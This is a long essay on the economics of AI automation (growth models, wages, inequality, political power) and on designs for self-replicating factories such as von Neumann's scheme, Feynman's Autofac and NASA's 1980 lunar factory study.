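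In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) use this framework to project growth. They first estimate how much of the past 70 years of growth came from automation. To do this, they ask ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines took over and when, and assume that businesses automated the tasks with above-average labour costs first. They find that machines improved at their tasks about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of later productivity growth would not have happened.

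In one simulation, automation also speeds up research, which leads to better machines and more automation. The paper's January draft projected output 4% above trend by 2040 and 19% above by 2060. The March version projects slower growth. If automation continues its historical pattern, incomes in 2060 are 13% above trend, and growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075.

In the paper's other, faster case, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and nearly reaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people still have to do some essential tasks. No real economy could have infinite income, so this result only means that growth in the model accelerates without limit. The fast case also starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate.

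Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) cites 13% by 2040 for Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, higher than in the March draft. The blogger expects at least 30% because he thinks automation will come sooner.

The historical estimates depend heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If tasks were automated at half the rate in those answers, the advantage of machines over people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic", and their exact percentages deserve little confidence, but the weak-link argument doesn't depend on them.

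### How much work people can keep

If machines could do every task, there would be no human weak links left. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review the theory and start with the simplest case:

Y = AK + BL

When machines can build more machines, growth compounds without extra workers. If the number of new machines each one can build in a year also rises, growth keeps accelerating. Jones and Tonetti reach the same conclusion for full automation, so the two papers disagree much less than one would think from their headline numbers.

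Binder replies to the weak-link argument by saying that when automation is nearly complete, people freed from other tasks can move to the ones machines can't do. If people must still do one task in twenty, twenty times as many of them can work on it, and production can grow twentyfold before it needs more workers. He expects engineers to have automated the remaining tasks by then.

We can check this with Trammell and Korinek's formulas. Suppose all tasks are equally important, people do all of them at first, and machines then do most of them in unlimited quantities. The table shows how many times larger output could become.

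| Share of tasks people keep | Workers don't move, σ = 0.3 | Workers move, σ = 0 | Workers move, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 1.3 | 2 | 2.7 |
| One fifth | 2.0 | 5 | 10 |
| One tenth | 2.7 | 10 | 27 |
| One twentieth | 3.6 | 20 | 72 |

Binder's twentyfold figure therefore comes from the strictest version of his argument, in which doing more of one task can't make up for doing less of another. In that version, people could keep a tenth of the work and the economy would still reach the tenfold output that material abundance requires, but if they kept a fifth, growth would stall at fivefold.

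In their simplest calculation, Jones and Tonetti find that automating all office work with infinite productivity would raise output by less than a fifth. Like the column in which workers stay put, this calculation holds the output of every other task fixed, so no former office workers move into other jobs, such as electrical work.

Binder's reply is weakest on retraining. A redundant lorry driver may never become a good surgeon, and the remaining tasks would probably be hard to learn, since machines would otherwise already do them. The reply is more convincing for factories than for the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep for decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and sitting up at night with a confused dementia patient. Of these, only the wiring could delay the construction of more factories.

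In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes the disagreement largely to weak links. But Jones and Tonetti's full simulation also lets workers move between tasks, so its slow growth comes mostly from the pace of automation. In their data, the share of tasks that people do fell from 67% in 1950 to 19% in 2023. If it kept falling at the same percentage rate, it would take about 170 more years to reach a twentieth of its present level. The decline is somewhat faster in their simulation, while Binder starts with machines that can already do the work. The main dispute is over whether AI will automate tasks at the speed of earlier machines or much faster.

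### Cost disease

Even if factories grew quickly, some services would become expensive. Automation might cut the labour needed to make a washing machine to a tenth, but an hour of human childcare still takes an hour of a carer's time. If wages elsewhere rise, carers will leave unless parents pay them more, so the price of childcare rises relative to that of washing machines. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol.

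Cost disease slows the growth of gross domestic product (GDP) because people spend a growing share of their money on the slow-growing services. If goods fell to a tenth of all spending, a 20% rise in the output of goods would add only two percentage points to GDP growth. Factories could then double their output every few years while GDP growth looked ordinary. This explains some of the gap between Binder's projections and those of the surveyed economists, since he measures physical output and they forecast GDP. It probably doesn't explain most of the gap, because an economy that was rapidly building factories would also spend much of its money on them.

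Trammell and Korinek describe a worse situation for ordinary people, in which machines could replace people in making machines but not in making consumer goods. The number of machines would then grow quickly, but the supply of human workers would limit consumption. In a middle case, consumption grows at a fraction of the rate of machinery. If that fraction were a third and machinery grew by 60% a year, consumption would grow by 20% a year, and workers would keep two-thirds of the income from consumer goods. They treat this as a special case because it depends on one exact form of the production function, but it shows that industry can grow much faster than living standards.

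### Things machines can't multiply

Building more factories doesn't create more beachfront. If everyone in a city became ten times richer, they could all bid ten times as much for the flats with the best view, but the same number of people would live in them. Economists call a good positional if its value depends on how it compares with what other people have. Fame and a place at the most prestigious university are examples.

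Wealthy Americans today enjoy many positional goods, including exclusive neighbourhoods and the services of people poorer than themselves. A tenfold increase in output could give everyone a house and car like theirs, but not their place in society. This wouldn't prevent material abundance, but some people would still feel poor.

Rising land prices could do more direct harm, because everyone needs somewhere to live. Owners of natural resources now receive less than 5% of income. Trammell and Korinek show that if production needed land and nothing could replace it, landowners would eventually receive almost all income. If machines could partly make up for scarce land, landowners' share might stay at 5%, and full automation would still raise long-run growth more than tenfold. In either case, tenants with no other source of income could struggle to afford housing, since companies might outbid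 them for land for factories and solar farms.

Human attention is limited too. If every family wanted a full-time human nanny, there would be nobody left to do anything else. In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) thinks machines with enough computing power could make up for much of the missing human touch. He asks whether an anxious patient would insist on a human therapist if a system equivalent to a team of world experts was available at any hour, and many might not. But people who go to a football match or a religious service often want other people there, and a better machine doesn't meet that wish.

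### What workers would earn

Labour's share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work. In American private business it was about 65% in 1950 and 58% in 2023, by Jones and Tonetti's figures. In the equation Y = AK + BL, if machines (K) multiply while the number of workers (L) stays the same, labour's share falls towards zero. Wages can still rise as this happens. If output rises a hundredfold and wages double, workers are better off but their share is a fiftieth of what it was.

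Restrepo, who sits on an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, works out what wages would be once AI can do any job. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as energy production and food supply, which the economy needs more of to grow, from supplementary work, which it doesn't and which may include crafts and hospitality. As computing becomes abundant, companies automate every bottleneck. People may keep some supplementary work because automating it isn't worth the computing power.

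A worker's pay then depends on the cost of the computing that could replace them. If an AI accountant needs $30,000 of computing a year, nobody will pay a human more than $30,000 for the same work. In bottleneck jobs, pay wouldn't fall below that either, since companies could hire people and use the computing elsewhere. Supplementary work would pay less than the cost of replacing it. Restrepo concludes that average wages would be higher than before AGI, although they would stop rising with the economy.

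Trammell and Korinek explain that robots affect existing workers much as immigrants do. If the newcomers have different strengths from the existing workers, both groups gain from trade and total wages rise, though people whose skills are most like the newcomers' may lose.

Labour's share of income wouldn't vanish at once. By Restrepo's figures, all the world's computers perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Computers would need about a hundred times the combined capacity of human workers before labour's share was certain to fall below 1%. If there are four billion workers and computing capacity doubles every ten months, the recent pace for Nvidia's chips according to Trammell and Korinek, this would take 18 to 24 years.

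*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) reaches a gloomier result. In its model, tasks differ in how much computing they require, and machines take over the easier ones first. Wages rise at first because people concentrate on the remaining tasks and have more machinery to help them, but wages can later collapse even while some tasks still need people.

Wages can fall if automation advances faster than machines are built. Suppose a machine and a worker are equally productive at any task both can do. When machines can do 90% of tasks, the economy needs nine machines per worker to keep workers scarce on the remaining 10%, and when machines can do 99%, it needs 99. If automation advances from 90% to 99% before anyone builds the extra machines, some people have to go back to tasks that machines can do, and everyone's wage falls to what a machine would earn.

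Korinek and Suh simulate full automation within 5 and within 20 years. Growth is up to ten times faster than usual, but wages collapse in both cases. In another scenario, AI quickly automates many jobs but leaves a long tail of hard ones, and wages fall, then recover once enough machines exist. Wages can also keep rising if society reserves enough "nostalgic jobs" for people, such as priest and judge. Slowing automation would help workers too, but the economy would give up a growing part of its potential output.

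Restrepo's result differs from Korinek and Suh's partly because Restrepo compares wages after AGI with wages before it, while wages in Korinek and Suh's model rise before they collapse. Trammell and Korinek add that the final wage depends on quantities nobody can observe today, so two versions of a model can fit past data equally well and predict different wages. They also find that scarce land makes falling wages more likely. If robots improve quickly, investors may move money out of equipment that makes workers productive and into robots. If equipment receives a third of the income in the part of the economy that employs people, productivity there would have to grow at least half as fast as robots improve to keep wages from falling.

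### A tenfold economy with few owners

In a hypothetical country, 100 working people produce $10 million of goods a year. Wages account for $6 million, so each person earns $60,000. Ten of them own all the machines and share the other $4 million. Automation then raises output tenfold, to $100 million, while prices and wages stay the same. The next table shows each person's yearly income. The tax shown there falls on income from machines, and the government divides the proceeds equally among all 100 people.

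| | Before automation | Tenfold output, no tax | 10% tax | 50% tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person without machines | $60,000 | $60,000 | $154,000 | $530,000 |
| Owner of machines | $460,000 | $9.46 million | $8.61 million | $5.23 million |

Without the tax, ninety people gain nothing from a tenfold rise in output. If their wages fell, these people would become poorer despite the growth. A 10% tax would more than double their incomes, and even a 50% tax would leave the owners more than eleven times as rich as before.

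Real ownership is less concentrated than this. In the rapid scenario, economists forecast that the richest tenth of Americans would hold 80% of wealth by 2050, a share they last held in 1939, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If the richest ten people in the example owned 80% of the machines, the other ninety would average about $269,000 each without redistribution, but those with no savings would still receive only their wages.

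Taxing the owners is the simplest remedy in theory. But governments now rely heavily on taxes on wages, and many let companies deduct the cost of machines, so they would have to redesign their tax systems as wages shrank. Owners might move their factories abroad to avoid the tax. A high tax would also take money that would otherwise fund growth during the years when the economy was reinvesting half or more of its output.

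Economists aren't enthusiastic about large transfers. In the survey, 37% supported a universal basic income, compared with 48% of the public, and 46% opposed a tax on computing. Their favourite policy was retraining, which 72% supported. Retraining makes sense while people can move to jobs that machines can't do, but it offers little once machines can do nearly everything more cheaply.

The public could also own some of the machines. Alaska does something similar with oil, and has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an investment fund since 1982. Or people could own shares individually. If the ninety in the example held a tenth of the machines between them, each would receive about $104,000 a year on top of their wages. They would need to get the shares early, since people with no income to spare can't buy them later. Some would also sell their shares when short of money.

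Another reply is that goods would become so cheap that nobody would need much income. This is true for anyone whose income falls more slowly than prices, such as a pensioner with a fixed payment. But workers' wages may fall along with prices if the robots that compete with them become cheaper as quickly as food and clothing do. Cheap goods would help more by allowing a rich government or a few rich donors to provide for everyone with a small part of total output, if they wanted to.

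### Governments that don't need their citizens

Binder's main worry is whether they would want to. Governments have historically needed people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, which gave citizens some power over their rulers. An automated economy could supply both revenue and weapons without their citizens' help. Binder argues that rulers who live on oil money can often ignore their people, and that full automation could put every government in that position. Strikes would lose their force too, because nobody would depend on the strikers' work.

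The oil comparison is suggestive but not conclusive. Norway has enormous oil revenues and remains a democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. Countries that are democratic when automation arrives might likewise keep their elections and courts. However, Norway's government still depends on its people's work and taxes, so its example can't show whether democratic institutions would survive if a government needed neither.

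The remedies for inequality affect political power differently. If the government taxes a few large owners, it will depend on them and may listen to them more than to voters. If the government owns the machines, it can pay everyone a generous income, but it also controls the income everyone depends on, which is close to the arrangement Binder fears. If private ownership is widespread, the government needs something from its citizens, though a government with an automated army could seize their shares. Cheap goods make it easy for rulers to keep people comfortable but give people no way to make them do so.

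None of these arrangements replaces the bargaining power people have when their work is needed. The best time to secure rights and ownership would therefore be before automation is complete, while governments and companies still rely on human work. Binder himself thinks politics will limit how widely people share in abundance more than any physical constraint will.

### Which problems the factory route shares

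The factory route would leave much more work for humans, so weak links would be a greater obstacle to growth. If one factory produces a millionth of the world's present output, reaching ten times that output takes ten million factories. They would need a billion people at 100 workers each, and four billion at 400 each, which is more than the world's labour force. The factory route can reach abundance only if each factory needs very few workers relative to its output.

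Cost disease would also be worse than on the AI route, because specialised factory software wouldn't teach children or treat patients. Land and status would be just as scarce.

Wages would probably hold up better. In Trammell and Korinek's analysis, abundant machinery raises wages quickly when machines can't fully replace people, as long as land doesn't become too scarce. Engineers, nurses and teachers could earn much more in a world of cheap goods, though factory workers might lose their jobs. Governments would still need skilled people and could still tax their wages, so citizens would keep some of their bargaining power. But a few companies or a single government could own the factories, and anyone who received no share of the output would face the same problem as the ninety people without machines.

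## What a factory needs in order to copy itself

The factory route depends on factories that can copy themselves with little help from workers or suppliers. Many people have doubted that a machine could copy itself at all. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the record of a NASA summer study, lists the usual arguments. One is that an assembly line can make a car, but no number of cars can make an assembly line, so machines seem able to make only things simpler than themselves. Another is that a machine would need a description of itself to work from. If the description is part of the machine, it would have to contain a description of the description, and so on for ever.

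### Von Neumann's scheme

John von Neumann, in *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture from 1948, showed how a machine could get round both problems. He imagined it floating in a reservoir with an endless supply of about a dozen kinds of simple part. The machine has three components:

- The constructor reads a description of any machine and builds that machine from the parts.
- The copier duplicates any description it receives.
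- The controller runs the other two in the right order.

To make this machine copy itself, an engineer writes a description of all three components and inserts it. The controller then goes through three steps:

1. It starts the constructor, which picks up a part, tests whether it is the right one, throws it back if not and joins it to the others if so. Eventually there is a second machine with no description inside.
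2. It starts the copier, which duplicates the description.
3. It inserts the duplicate into the second machine and releases it.

The machine has to follow the description to build a second machine, and it also has to copy the description for the second machine to use. Without that copy, the second machine would have no instructions and could make nothing.

Copying also avoids the infinite regress, because the copier can duplicate a description without interpreting it. A company could have builders follow a manual to put up a second factory, then photocopy the manual for the new factory. The manual has to explain how to build a photocopier, but it doesn't have to contain a copy of its own text.

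Living cells work similarly, reading DNA to build proteins and copying it when they divide. Von Neumann compared his description to a gene five years before Watson and Crick published the structure of DNA. He also explained how a machine could build something more complicated than itself, given a long enough description. He thought only machines above some minimum complexity could do this, and that simpler machines could only make things simpler than themselves.

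The description can include a product as well as the machine. An error in the instructions for the product changes the product but doesn't affect the copying, whereas an error in the instructions for the machine will usually stop it from copying itself. The owners of a self-replicating factory could therefore switch it from making tractors to making lorries without changing the instructions for building another factory.

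This shows only that self-copying is logically possible. Von Neumann's machine is supplied with finished parts, and he set aside how it would be fuelled. If the parts are complicated enough, copying becomes trivial. Freitas and Gilbreath give the example of a robot that only has to insert a fuse into an otherwise complete robot. The practical question is how much of itself a factory can make.

### Closure and the last few per cent

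A self-replicating system's closure is the share of its parts, materials, energy and control that it supplies itself. A workshop has full parts closure if it can make every piece of every machine in it. For materials closure, it must also make all the materials in those pieces from rock, air and water. Energy closure means building its own power supply, and control closure means running without outside instructions.

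Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, see no fundamental obstacle to full closure. They cite the argument that all the factories in the United States can together evidently make more factories, and they mention Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, which took in ore, coal and rubber and made nearly every part of a car. The Rouge is weaker evidence, since a plant can make every part of a car without being able to make its own furnaces and presses. The country is a better example, but its factories rely on millions of workers, so it doesn't show how small or automatic such a system could be.

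A factory also has to make enough of each part, fast enough. Suppose a copy needs 200 ball bearings and the factory has one grinder. If each bearing takes three hours, the factory needs at least 25 days to copy itself, however fast its other machines are. At six hours a bearing, it needs at least 50 days.

Designers usually plan to import a few difficult items, which they call vitamins after the substances the human body needs but can't make. According to Freitas and Merkle, several studies of manufacturing in space concluded that 90 to 96% closure was attainable, though for systems that didn't copy themselves. At 96% closure, imports would make up only 4% of the total weight. Raising closure to 98% would halve that share, doubling what a factory could build from each tonne of imports.

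Those last few per cent are the hardest because each new machine may need things the factory can't yet make. To make its own bearings, a factory needs a precision grinder, which itself contains bearings, a motor and sensors. Special alloys need scarce metals and carefully controlled furnaces, and sensors need very pure materials.

Chips are the extreme case of a small part that needs a large machine to make it. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a chip-making machine weighs about 35,000 times as much as the few ounces of chips inside it. At one chip a minute, the machine could make its own weight in chips in 24 days. But it is far too large and complicated to put in every small factory, when one chip plant could supply thousands of them.

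### The Autofac

Engineer Carl Feynman's *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (2024) proposes a small factory that accepts such imports. Feynman posted the design on LessWrong on 7 August and hopes it could provide material abundance without superhuman AI. He calls the machine an Autofac, after a Philip K. Dick story about automated factories that make "miniature replicas" of factories. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes the story as perhaps one of the first accounts of machines copying themselves on their own.

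An Autofac is a metal shed one metre on each side, weighing about 50 kg. Inside, a two-armed robot 30 cm tall works with machine tools a fifth of the normal size, including a milling machine, a lathe, a grinder that can make ball bearings and an oven for hardening steel. Other equipment winds motors, rolls sheet metal and draws wire. The Autofac uses 3 kilowatts of electricity continuously, and most of its software runs in a distant data centre.

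To make a copy, the owner feeds in a 60 kg package of steel castings, electronics and other supplies. The Autofac first builds a second shed against its own back door, to keep the rain out, and then fills it with machines over about five weeks. The process leaves a can of scrap and used lubricant. Between copies, the owner could earn money by using the Autofac to make metal parts from customers' drawings, as some small firms do today.

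By weight, the supplies are 92% steel, 6% lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2% everything else, such as copper wire, grinding wheels, insulation and electronics. Feynman scaled these shares from the American economy, so they are only a rough guide.

In von Neumann's terms, the robot and machine tools are the constructor, and the design files are the description. The description is easy to copy because every Autofac can use the same files. Closure is much less complete, and would remain so even after the Autofacs built the windmills and steel mills that Feynman plans next.

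| | First Autofac | With windmills and steel mills |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | Most metal parts, but no castings or electronics | Nearly all metal parts, but no electronics |
| Materials | None | Steel, about 92% by weight |
| Energy | None | All |
| Control | Mostly outside software, with some human help | Mostly outside software, with some human help |

### Where the five weeks come from

Feynman began with the prices of the machines in an ordinary machine shop. He subtracted the cost of the steel and treated the rest as wages for the people who made them. This suggested that one machinist would need about a year to build another shop, and a professional machinist he asked agreed. He then made three adjustments:

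1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 1/10 of a year, or about five weeks

The factor of one fifth accounts for size, since a small cutting tool that moves as fast as a large one crosses a part a fifth as long in a fifth of the time. The factor of one quarter accounts for the Autofac working day and night, and the factor of two accounts for its robot being clumsier than a person.

Feynman thinks the machinist-year is probably too high, since prices also include transport, marketing and profit. He concedes that it could be too low if toolmakers use labour-saving equipment he forgot to include. The adjustment for size is also generous, because size affects only how long movement takes, not how long it takes to work out why a part doesn't fit.

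The clumsiness factor is a guess, and it has a large effect on growth:

| Robot's time compared with a machinist's | Copying time | Machines after three years | Time to a billion machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as long | 5 weeks | 1.07 billion | 3 years |
| 4 times | 10 weeks | 33,000 | 6 years |
| 10 times | 26 weeks | 64 | 15 years |
| 20 times | 1 year | 8 | 30 years |

### From one machine to a billion

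In Feynman's version, the number of Autofacs doubles ten times a year, so one becomes about a thousand after a year and a billion after three. He would put them on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic, which has iron ore and constant wind, and only 15,000 inhabitants in an area larger than California.

After the first year, the Autofacs would start building windmills and a steel mill. The mill would heat iron-rich rock, blow hydrogen through it to free the iron, and melt the iron with a little carbon. Feynman guesses that the smallest practical mill could supply 15,000 Autofacs. He hasn't worked out how much electricity the mill would need.

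He writes that a billion Autofacs would amount to about a third of the world's industrial capacity. This is roughly right for steel, since they would use about 550 million tonnes a year and the world's steelworks make around 1.9 billion. But industry does much more than shape steel, so a third is probably too high. Even if it were right, the tenfold output that material abundance requires would take 30 billion Autofacs.

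Power would slow them down first. Modern wind turbines contain roughly 100 tonnes of steel per megawatt of capacity and deliver about a third of that capacity on average. Supplying an Autofac with a steady 3 kilowatts would therefore take about 0.9 tonnes of steel, 18 times the Autofac's own weight. Even if a kilogram of turbine took only a tenth as much work to make as a kilogram of machine tools, building the turbine would add nine weeks to every five-week cycle, and reaching a billion machines would take more than eight years.

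Building larger windmills wouldn't save much steel. Feynman had assumed that a windmill's output rises with the fifth power of its height, but he accepted a reader's calculation that it rises with about the 2.4th power, while the material needed rises almost with the cube.

The island may also be too small. Feynman sets aside 400,000 square kilometres, or 400 square metres per machine, so the windmills would have to produce 7.5 watts per square metre. Large wind farms typically produce two or three, enough to power about a third of the billion machines.

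### What imports do to growth

Once the Autofacs have steel and power, Feynman would send each new one a "starter pack" of about a kilogram with everything else it needs. A billion packs would weigh about a million tonnes. The packs seem to leave out lubricant, which makes up 6% of a 60 kg package. Supplying it to a billion Autofacs would add another 3.6 million tonnes, unless they can make it from carbon dioxide.

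The packs would be hard to make. Each one contains processors, cameras, radios and motor controllers, which makes it at least as complicated as a smartphone, and the world's phone makers ship only about 1.2 billion phones a year. Shipping the packs wouldn't be hard, since three of the largest ore carriers could take a million tonnes in one trip.

Suppose suppliers can deliver at most S packs a year. If g is the growth rate without that limit and N is the number of machines, then

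machines added per year = gN or S, whichever is smaller

With few machines, gN is the smaller number and growth is exponential. Once N reaches S/g, the colony adds the same number of machines every year, and growth is linear. Ten doublings a year correspond to a g of 6.9, which gives these results:

| Packs available per year | Machines when packs run short | Time to a billion machines |
|---|---|---|
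| 10 million | 1.4 million | 102 years |
| 100 million | 14 million | 12 years |
| 1 billion | 144 million | 3.6 years |
| No limit | Never | 3 years |

An industry the size of today's phone industry could therefore supply a billion Autofacs with little delay. Supplying 30 billion at the same rate would take about 33 years.

These figures assume that no machine wears out. Feynman expects an Autofac to make at least seven copies in its lifetime, which would take 36 weeks. If each machine then broke down permanently, a billion packs a year could sustain only 700 million machines, and growth would stop. Owners would have to build machines that last longer, or salvage the electronics from worn-out ones.

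Suppliers could also expand. If they made 10% more packs every year, the weak-link problem would eventually limit growth in the number of Autofacs to 10% a year too, however quickly the machines could copy themselves.

Packs would probably not get as much cheaper with volume as Feynman hopes, because factories already make cameras and processors by the billion. A billion packs would cost $100 billion at $100 each, or $1 trillion at $1,000 each. Weight is therefore a misleading measure of closure. One reader suggested measuring it by sale value or number of workers instead, and Feynman agreed that the packs are worth far more per kilogram than steel.

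Making the packs on the island would require another set of industries. Another reader pointed out that even chips like those of the 1980s need a couple of dozen exotic, very pure ingredients. A third estimated that a machine able to make almost any metal part would take 100 to 1,000 years of work by top engineers. Circuit boards, plastics, lubricants, furnace linings and protective coatings would add to that work.

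Human help is also an import. If one person could look after 1,000 Autofacs, a billion of them would need a million people. Feynman hopes to solve each new problem once and send the answer to every machine, but he admits he can't prove that problems would become rarer quickly enough.

### Wear, alloys and precision

Several objections from Feynman's readers concern the machine shop. Cutting steel wears out the cutting tool, and manufacturers now mostly use carbide tools, which an Autofac couldn't make. Feynman would go back to hardened steel tools. When one became blunt, the robot would soften it with heat, cut a new edge and harden it again.

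Steel tools would work, since machinists used them for generations. But a reader pointed out that high-speed steel, which Feynman describes as ordinary steel with a different crystal structure, contains uncommon metals. Plain tool steel avoids these metals but wears faster and has to cut more slowly, so either the starter packs would become heavier or each copy would take longer.

Worn tools also interrupt the work. One reader described a company that had spent more than a decade trying to fully automate its machining. Operators still changed the cutting edges once or twice a shift, and after each change they spent 30 to 60 minutes adjusting the machine until parts came out the right size. The adjustments alone take 6 to 25% of an eight-hour shift. Operators sometimes also had to clear tangled metal shavings every 15 minutes.

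Feynman replied that a pair of robot arms could do all these jobs. That is plausible, but he gave no example of a robot that does them reliably. The same reader reported that the company's imperfect automation was still more productive than manual work, so an Autofac could be useful well before it could run unattended.

Alloys caused more trouble for the design. Feynman thinks that about six would be enough, and notes that machinists often make good parts from unidentified scrap. He is probably right that a crude machine shop doesn't need thousands of alloys. But his list mistakenly called for neodymium magnets in the motor cores. A reader thought that these cores are normally made of thin, insulated plates of a special electrical steel, and added that the oven would need heating elements of another alloy. Using the wrong alloy might also increase energy use, tool wear or processing several-fold,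 though Feynman doubts this is common. His reply therefore supports the claim that the machine would work, but not that it would work quickly or cheaply.

Copies of copies might also become less accurate. If errors grew by 10% with each generation, they would be about 17 times as large after 30 generations. One reader asked whether an Autofac could make a drill bit as accurate as the one it was using, to a ten-thousandth of an inch.

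Feynman answers that engineers solved this problem between 1750 and 1840, when they learned to make precise tools with less precise ones. One technique is lapping, which means rubbing surfaces together with abrasive powder. If a worker laps three metal plates against one another in pairs, all three pairs can fit together only when every plate is flat. An Autofac could make accurate reference surfaces this way without starting from one.

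This is Feynman's strongest reply. Von Neumann's scheme also helps, because each Autofac would work from the original design files rather than measurements of its own worn parts. Lapping would still take time in every generation, and it needs abrasive powder, which Feynman left off his list of supplies until the reader asked.

### Competing with the economy that already exists

Another reader argued that the whole industrial economy is already a self-replicating system, and that the Autofac is a version of it with arbitrary restrictions. Manufacturers choose carbide tools and moulded plastic because they cost less than steel alternatives, so a system that does without them should be less efficient and its products more expensive.

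Readers raised a similar objection to *Wealth from Self-Replicating Robots*, a proposal for a robot arm that would assemble copies of itself from parts ordered online. One reader imagined improving such a robot step by step: designing separate robots for mining, refining and power, making most of them larger, adding transport so that each could work in the best place, and then giving some of the jobs to people. The result would be the economy we already have, which grows by a few per cent a year.

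Feynman replies that his aim is speed. An Autofac has to make things worth more than its supplies, which he says much of Soviet industry failed to do, but beyond that he would accept waste for faster copying. He compares the Autofac with a full-sized automated machine shop that weighs 6,250 kg and copies itself in 25 weeks. After a year, one Autofac would have grown to 50 tonnes of machinery, and one machine shop to 25 tonnes. After two years, the totals would be 50,000 tonnes and 100 tonnes.

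Faster growth can make up for a lot of inefficiency. If Autofacs produced only a tenth as much per kilogram as ordinary machines, they could close the gap with 3.3 more doublings, which would take about four months. This works only while supplies are plentiful, since less productive machines need more steel, power and starter packs for the same output.

The comparison also leaves out the factories that make the starter packs. Feynman's five weeks covers only work inside the shed, while Binder's estimate that an automated economy could double in roughly a year includes every industry that supplies another.

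The supply of workers also limits growth today, so slow growth doesn't prove that specialised factories are bad at making more factories. Software good enough to run an Autofac could probably run ordinary machine shops as well. The Autofac would then have to compete with an existing economy that was growing much faster than it does now.

Jackson Wagner, a reader who wrote a long analysis of the design, would start with a much bigger system. A one-metre cube makes sense on a rocket, but container ships could bring Baffin Island a system a thousand times that size, with carbide tools, more alloys and its own lubricant plant. Feynman objects that larger machines take longer to copy themselves.

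That is true of a larger lathe, but not of a larger number of small ones. A thousand small machines could include some that made only bearings or cutting tools, and starting with a thousand would save the first year of growth. Wagner's version therefore looks better, although it would take more work to design.

Wagner also sees no reason to build a self-sufficient system in a city like Shenzhen, where nearby suppliers already sell every component. *Wealth from Self-Replicating Robots* likewise says that ordinary equipment would usually be cheaper. Self-replicating machines could still have an advantage where shipping is very expensive, demand changes suddenly or equipment is often destroyed. They could also be worth building where there are enough raw materials for a long period of exponential growth, which is why so many of the designs are for deserts and the Moon.

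## Self-replicating factories that have been designed and machines that have been built

### NASA's lunar factory

In 1979 a NASA working group considered how to make a million tonnes of solar cells on the Moon, enough for power satellites with a capacity of 500 gigawatts. Freitas and Merkle report that the group estimated an ordinary automated factory starting with 100 tonnes of machinery would need 6,000 years, while one that copied itself would need less than 20. NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, thought engineers could develop a self-replicating factory in a decade or so. In the summer of 1980 he urged a ten-week study to take up the idea, and four of its members broke away to design one.

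Their factory starts as a 100-tonne seed, which takes a year to unpack and then covers a disc 120 metres across. It has six main parts:

- Paving robots melt the soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs.
- Mining robots dig up soil around the edge and bring it in.
- A chemical plant separates the soil into useful elements with hydrofluoric acid.
- A fabrication section casts parts, finishes them with lasers and makes electronics.
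- Assembly robots join the parts into machines, and mobile robots install them.
- A canopy of solar cells over the whole disc supplies about 1.7 megawatts.

At that power, the factory would use about 150 megawatt-hours for each tonne of machinery it made, ten times the electricity needed to smelt a tonne of aluminium. The study's power estimates range from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, mostly because the chemical plant's needs were very uncertain. About 15 megawatts of sunlight falls on a disc this size at noon, so solar cells could plausibly supply 1.7 megawatts but not 11.5. If the high figure is right, the canopy would have to be several times larger.

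The amount of soil the factory has to process depends on how many elements its machines contain. Freitas and Gilbreath calculate that 45 tonnes of lunar soil could supply all the material for a tonne of machinery made from 18 elements. Machinery made from the 84 elements that American industry uses would take almost 3,000 tonnes, because some of those elements are very rare on the Moon. In both cases, 14 tonnes or less would supply more than 90% of the material. Freitas and Gilbreath therefore suggest it may be cheaper to import the last 5 to 10% from Earth. Engineers could also raise closure by designing machines that avoid rare elements, which looks easier than processing 60 times as much soil.

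The seed makes 100 tonnes of its own components in a working year. In the study's growth table, each working year takes two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stop during the two-week lunar night. If every factory builds a copy of itself, there are 512 factories after 20 calendar years, and together they make about 51,000 tonnes a year.

The study's headline figures are much higher: a million tonnes a year after 10 years and about 4 billion after 18, roughly the output of all human industry at the time. These are working years, so the calendar times are 20 and 36 years. They also assume that all the factories work together on one copy at a time, so that each new factory can start helping sooner. The study gives the working years needed to reach N factories as

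T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

This formula slightly underestimates the time needed. After the year of unpacking, one factory should need a full year to build the second, but the formula gives half a year, as if the second factory had helped to build itself. Correcting this adds almost one working year, so matching the industry of 1980 would take about 38 calendar years. If each factory built its own copy instead, it would take about 52.

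A full description of the seed would take up 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a memory card. Writing the software would be much harder than storing it. The study favoured a fully automatic factory but also considered having people on Earth operate the machines remotely.

NASA's leadership changed in 1981, and the new managers chose not to fund the work. A proposal to the National Science Foundation for research on self-replicating robots also failed. Frosch's decade passed long ago without a lunar factory, but that is only weak evidence against the design, since hardly anyone has tried to build one.

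### Auxons and the chemistry of dirt

In 1995 the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt published a design for machines that would build more of themselves from desert dirt, air and sunlight. They called the machines auxons, after the Greek word for "to grow". In *Robot, Build Thyself*, Bass traces the idea to a conversation about turning carbon dioxide into rock. Doing this on a useful scale would take more machinery than anyone could afford to buy, so the machinery would have to make itself.

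The auxons are robots 10 to 30 centimetres long, with about one for every ten square metres of ground. They run on electrified ceramic tracks among solar panels and furnaces. Some dig up the top layer of dirt or carry it to the furnaces, while others shape the metal into parts or assemble them. Kilns eight metres long make more track.

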